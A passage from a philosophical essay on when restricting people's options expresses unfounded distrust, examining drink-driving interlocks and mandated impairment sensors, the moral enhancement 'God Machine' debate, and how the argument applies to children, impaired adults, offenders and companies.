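Rich tests his framework on drink-driving, and US law provides for two kinds of device to prevent it. Courts already order convicted drivers to install an ignition interlock, a breathalyser that stops the car from starting if the driver has drunk too much. In 2021 Congress went further by directing the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require technology in new passenger cars that detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving. This technology must work passively, so drivers would not have to blow into anything.

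NHTSA had until 15 November 2024 to issue a final rule. It missed the deadline, as Dingell and Lujan (2025), two Democratic members of Congress, reminded it in a letter. In *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, the agency said it knew of no commercially available technology that detected alcohol impairment both passively and accurately. It had still not formally proposed a rule in late October, according to Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026).

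Some members of Congress want to stop the project. Hoodline (2026) reports that in January the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to cut off its funding. But the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) reports that in June the House Appropriations Committee voted to deny the money and let the transport secretary only study the technology. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still drafting its own transport spending bill in mid-November. So Congress had not repealed the requirement, but carmakers did not yet have to comply with it.

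### An interlock for a convicted driver

Suppose a court convicts Martin of drink-driving and orders him to use an interlock for a year. He loses the option of driving his car after drinking. He also loses the option of driving it sober without blowing into a tube first, which is a nuisance on cold mornings and embarrassing when he gives a colleague a lift.

The judge made the order because she thinks Martin might drive drunk again. She distrusts him in particular, but she has good evidence, so he cannot complain that her distrust is unfounded. He could complain if the order lasted thirty years, or if his employer used the conviction to justify keeping him away from the petty cash, because a drunk-driving conviction is poor evidence of how he will drive decades later or whether he will steal.

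The judge may also show Martin more trust by ordering the interlock than by taking away his licence. Losing his licence would leave him with fewer options and perhaps no way to get to work. If she orders the interlock, she still relies on him not to borrow his sister's car after drinking.

The danger to other people easily outweighs any reason to leave Martin able to drive drunk. NHTSA regards interlocks as proven to prevent drink-driving among people with previous convictions. MADD's *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026) gives a large total, but MADD campaigns for interlocks, and a driver whose attempt is blocked may try again an hour later or find another car.

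First-time offenders are a harder case. KFI AM 640's *Lawmakers Gut Major DUI Reform Bill* (2026) reports that a California Senate committee removed a requirement that they install interlocks. One conviction is much better evidence than the shop owner had about Ana. Still, a woman who was slightly over the limit the morning after a wedding has given less ground for distrust than a man who drove home drunk every Friday until the police caught him. A judge deciding case by case can consider this difference, but an automatic requirement treats both drivers alike.

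### A sensor in every new car

Ruth has never driven after drinking. When she goes to a party, she leaves her car at home. If she buys a new car with a sensor that works perfectly, she will lose only the option to drive it drunk.

The legislators who voted for the sensor had no opinion of Ruth. According to the NHTSA report, Americans make about 227 billion car journeys a year, and the government estimated that people drove while impaired by alcohol 127 million times in 2020. The figures come from different years, but together they suggest that about one journey in 1,800 involves an impaired driver. Like the librarian with 1,000 members, the legislators could think well of any particular driver and still have a good reason to act.

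They could also distrust Ruth's judgement when she is drunk without distrusting her when she is sober. Alcohol makes most people worse at judging whether they can drive, and sensible people know this. Some give their keys to the host when they arrive at a party. Kramer excludes drunk people from his argument for a similar reason. The sensor is therefore easier to justify than a device that stopped everyone from stealing, because an honest person has no similar reason to expect that she will later steal.

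Ruth can object that the sensor makes her own precaution unnecessary, since she has always made sure that she would not be near her car when her judgement was poor. But she can still choose how much to drink and how to get home, so the sensor leaves most of her responsible choices in place. It might even encourage less careful people to drive to the party and see whether the car will start afterwards.

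MADD told the Dallas Observer that "No one has the right to drive drunk" (*Plano US Rep Targets Anti-Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch' Tech*). Bader would add that a perfect sensor would not make drunk drivers unfree, since they have a duty not to drive. Intropi can accept that there is no such right and still think there was some reason to leave Ruth the option.

A real sensor would also prevent journeys that people have a right to make. Keith Self, a Republican congressman from Texas, imagined a woman who is fleeing an attacker but cannot start her car because the system wrongly classes her as impaired. Bader can object to preventing such journeys as strongly as Intropi can. Even if she had drunk too much, driving to the end of the road might still be the right thing to do.

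NHTSA warns that even a system with 99.9% accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of mistakes a year. A simple calculation gives a higher figure of about 227 million sober journeys wrongly stopped each year, if the sensor stopped one in every 1,000. If it also caught 99.9% of the 127 million drunk journeys, nearly two-thirds of the journeys it stopped would be sober.

Stopping sober drivers by mistake raises a problem of distrust as well as inconvenience. Naomi Dunn, a researcher at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, says in WSLS's *Federal law could require impaired driver detection technology in new vehicles* (2026) that public trust is especially important for technology that may be "making a judgment about whether or not you're okay to drive". Although a sensor can't distrust anyone, if officials approved one knowing that most of the drivers it stopped would be sober,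 they would be treating those drivers as drunk on poor evidence. They could reduce the problem by allowing a second test or an emergency override.

On the other side, 12,429 people died in 2023 in crashes involving at least one driver over the legal limit. MADD cites an estimate that the technology would eventually save more than 10,000 lives a year. At an error rate of one in 1,000, it would wrongly block about 23,000 journeys for each life saved. Many people would accept this if each mistake delayed them by five minutes, but not if it left some of them stranded at night. If engineers could make the mistakes very rare, the main consideration left against the technology would be the reason to leave people like Ruth able to drive drunk, which is far too weak to outweigh the lives saved.

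Rich recalls that in the 1970s NHTSA briefly required interlocks that prevented people from driving without a seat belt, but Congress forbade the requirement after a public outcry. Those interlocks mainly protected the people they restricted, so Kramer could object that they showed distrust of competent adults' judgement. He cannot make the same objection to a sensor that protects other road users from drunk drivers.

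### The freedom to fall

The debate about moral enhancement is about changing people themselves. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that technology was making it easier for a few people to do enormous harm, and that we should look for biological as well as educational ways to make people morally better. For example, a drug might strengthen sympathy or the sense of fairness.

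John Harris, a British bioethicist who supports many other kinds of enhancement, objected in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). His central phrase comes from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God describes man as "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks there is no virtue in doing what one cannot avoid doing, so if a drug made it impossible for a nurse to be cruel, she would deserve no credit for being gentle. He would rather improve people's reasoning and education, which would leave them free to act badly.

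This objection works only against an enhancement that removes the choice. If a drug merely made the nurse more sympathetic, she could still be cruel, just as naturally kind people can. Some kind people could never bring themselves to torture anyone, and we do not usually think this makes them less free or less good.

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012), Savulescu and Persson therefore imagined a device that really would remove the freedom to fall. The God Machine is a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and intentions. It ignores small lies and petty cheating. But when someone is about to commit murder, it changes his intention, and he believes he decided against it himself.

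Savulescu and Persson argue that people who never form such intentions would live as they do now, and would act well for their own reasons. Locke described a man who wakes in a locked room, finds a friend there and gladly stays. He stays voluntarily, although he could not have left. Similarly, a woman who never wanted to kill anyone could still deserve credit for her gentleness. Savulescu and Persson accept that the machine would reduce the would-be murderer's freedom, but they think freedom is only one value among others and that his victim's life matters more. They also consider people who choose to be connected to the machine, as Ulysses chose to have his crew tie him to the mast.

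### Little Alex

Michael Hauskeller supports the objection from freedom with an example from Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange* (1962). Alex, a violent teenager, undergoes a treatment that makes him sick whenever he thinks of violence. He stops attacking people only because he can't bear the sickness. The prison chaplain fears that Alex will no longer be capable of moral choice, and Hauskeller thinks a morally enhanced person may have the same problem. He argues that we must be able to be bad in order to be good, so an enhancement that takes away our ability to be bad destroys something valuable even if it prevents a great deal of harm.

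The philosopher John Danaher replied in *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom* (2018). He argues that moral freedom is probably not good in itself. He calls it an axiological catalyst, meaning that it makes good actions better and bad actions worse. This resembles Pellegrino's view that freedom has no value of its own but affects the value of other things. If Danaher is right, Alex's freedom only made his assaults worse, because he chose them.

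Danaher also argues that moral enhancement need not undermine freedom. Alex's treatment was crude because it worked through nausea and didn't help him better understand why he should not hurt people. A treatment that helped him notice his victims' fear and care about it would leave him acting on reasons.

Danaher's point about catalysts leaves open whether the God Machine would take anything from honest people. If freedom makes good actions better, they lose something when the machine removes it, even though they never notice. Who loses depends on which kind of freedom has this effect. If a person must have been *able* to do wrong, as Harris and Hauskeller think, the machine makes everyone's restraint less valuable. If she need only act for her own reasons, only the people whose minds it alters lose anything. Locke's contented man supports the second view, but the bookkeeper who stays honest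 beside an open safe still seems to do something she could not do beside a locked one.

### Trust or moral choice?

We can separate this debate from the argument from trust by imagining that, instead of someone building the God Machine, a harmless spore drifts in from the sea and makes everyone who breathes it unable to commit murder. Harris and Hauskeller would have to say that people had lost just as much as if a government had done it. But nobody has distrusted anyone, so the argument from trust does not apply.

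Suppose a government installs a God Machine because ministers believe, on no good evidence, that people from one province are murderers. It connects only those people to the machine, which never works, so they can still do everything they could before. Harris could object only to the attempt, but the government has clearly treated those people as untrustworthy.

Harris, Hauskeller and Brownsword rely on the value of moral choice, and Danaher is replying to them. Intropi's point about refusal is close to theirs, because it concerns whether our restraint makes a difference, but his point about recognising people as moral agents rests on trust. Someone who accepts everything Danaher says can therefore still object to a machine that other people impose out of unfounded distrust.

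A God Machine for everyone is less clearly distrustful in this way, because its builders would know that a few people commit murder but not who will. The machine's constant monitoring is a better ground for complaint. The librarian learns nothing about the members from a lock on a coin cabinet, whereas the God Machine searches everyone's mind to find a few murderers. Most of us would mind if the police searched every house in town for one stolen bicycle, even if they treated every household alike. People who connect themselves voluntarily have no such complaint against anyone else, though Harris could still say that they had given up their virtue.

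The God Machine is also a problem for Intropi's reply to Bader, which treats people who intend to commit murder differently from people who do not. The machine acts only on people who are about to kill. But because it would stop anyone who tried, it makes murder impossible for everybody, on Kramer's account of unfreedom.

An ordinary bodyguard does the same on a smaller scale. If he is quick enough, no guest at a reception can stab the ambassador, though he never touches any guest who behaves. Intropi could say that there is some reason against having bodyguards, but few people will believe that. Or he could say that being ready to stop wrongdoers is not the kind of interference that matters. But the owner could then replace the steel door with a guard who stands in the back room and stops only people who reach for the safe. Ana would be no more able to steal than before. If she still minded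 the guard, the most likely explanation would again be that the owner hired him out of distrust of her.

### Whom the argument protects

The restricted people discussed so far have mostly been competent and honest adults. Kramer's version of the argument from trust applies to people with enough judgement to look after their own good. The other version, about moral commitment, applies to people who can understand what they owe to others and act on it. Intropi's broader claim about interference requires only that a being can set ends and act on them.

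Intropi limits his conclusion about wrongful options to people who are motivated to act morally. This seems too strict for a complaint about unfounded distrust. Suppose Ana's colleague Victor doesn't care about honesty and refrains from stealing only because he fears prison. The owner has no evidence of this and fits a lock because he dislikes Victor's accent. The owner has still wronged Victor, even if Victor is not the person we most want to defend. If only people with good motives could be wronged in this way, we would have to know Victor's motives before we could say whether the owner had mistreated him. It should be enough that Victor can act on moral reasons and has given no one good grounds to think he won't.

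Small children do not have this ability, or have it only in part. Putting a gate across the stairs does not insult a two-year-old, because she cannot judge the danger. One of her purposes is to get up the stairs, so on Intropi's broader view there may be some reason to leave the gate open, but her safety easily outweighs it.

Older children are harder to classify because their abilities develop unevenly. A fifteen-year-old may be very bad at deciding when to go to bed but completely honest about money. If her parents lock away their cash without any reason to suspect her, she can complain much as Ana does. Even if they are unsure of her, they may have a reason to leave some money on the kitchen table, so that she has the chance to become someone they can trust. But that reason concerns her moral development, and it would not show that locking the money away insulted her.

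Adults with impaired judgement can also merit trust in their intentions without meriting trust in their competence. If a man with dementia may leave the gas on, his daughter does not wrong him by fitting a cooker that turns itself off, provided she has checked what he can still manage. But she would wrong him by hiding her handbag whenever he visited, because his forgetfulness is no reason to suspect that he would steal.

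The harder question is who decides that someone's judgement is impaired. Kramer's exceptions are open to abuse if a foolish choice is enough to show incapacity. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 addresses this by requiring people to assume that an adult can make her own decisions unless someone establishes otherwise, and by forbidding them to treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise. This fits the argument from trust well, because anyone who wants to restrict her must find the evidence.

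People with a record of wrongdoing have given others some of that evidence. But they can still act rightly, so distrust that goes beyond what they have done can wrong them. In 1994, Holton described a shopkeeper who discovers that a new employee has a conviction for petty theft and has to decide whether to let him use the till. The shopkeeper can choose to rely on him without being sure that he is honest, perhaps to draw him back into the moral community, but the argument from trust does not require this. If the theft was recent, the shopkeeper does not wrong the man by keeping him off the till for a while. But if the man has worked there honestly for ten years, those years are much better evidence of whether he is honest than his old conviction is.

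Organisations are a different case, because it is hard to believe that anyone insults a haulage firm by requiring its lorries to have speed limiters. Yet on Hawley's account we can trust a company, because it can make commitments and fail to keep them. It can also pursue goals, if we allow that its decisions are more than those of the people who work there. English libel law also treats companies differently from people. A person can sue over serious harm to her reputation even if it costs her no money, but under the Defamation Act 2013 a company that trades for profit must show that the harm has caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss.

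The firm's drivers are people, however, and a restriction on the firm can fall on them. If the law requires a limiter in every heavy lorry, the drivers don't have much reason to take it personally. The firm's two Polish drivers would have more reason to if the manager fitted limiters only to their lorries, when neither had ever had a speeding ticket.
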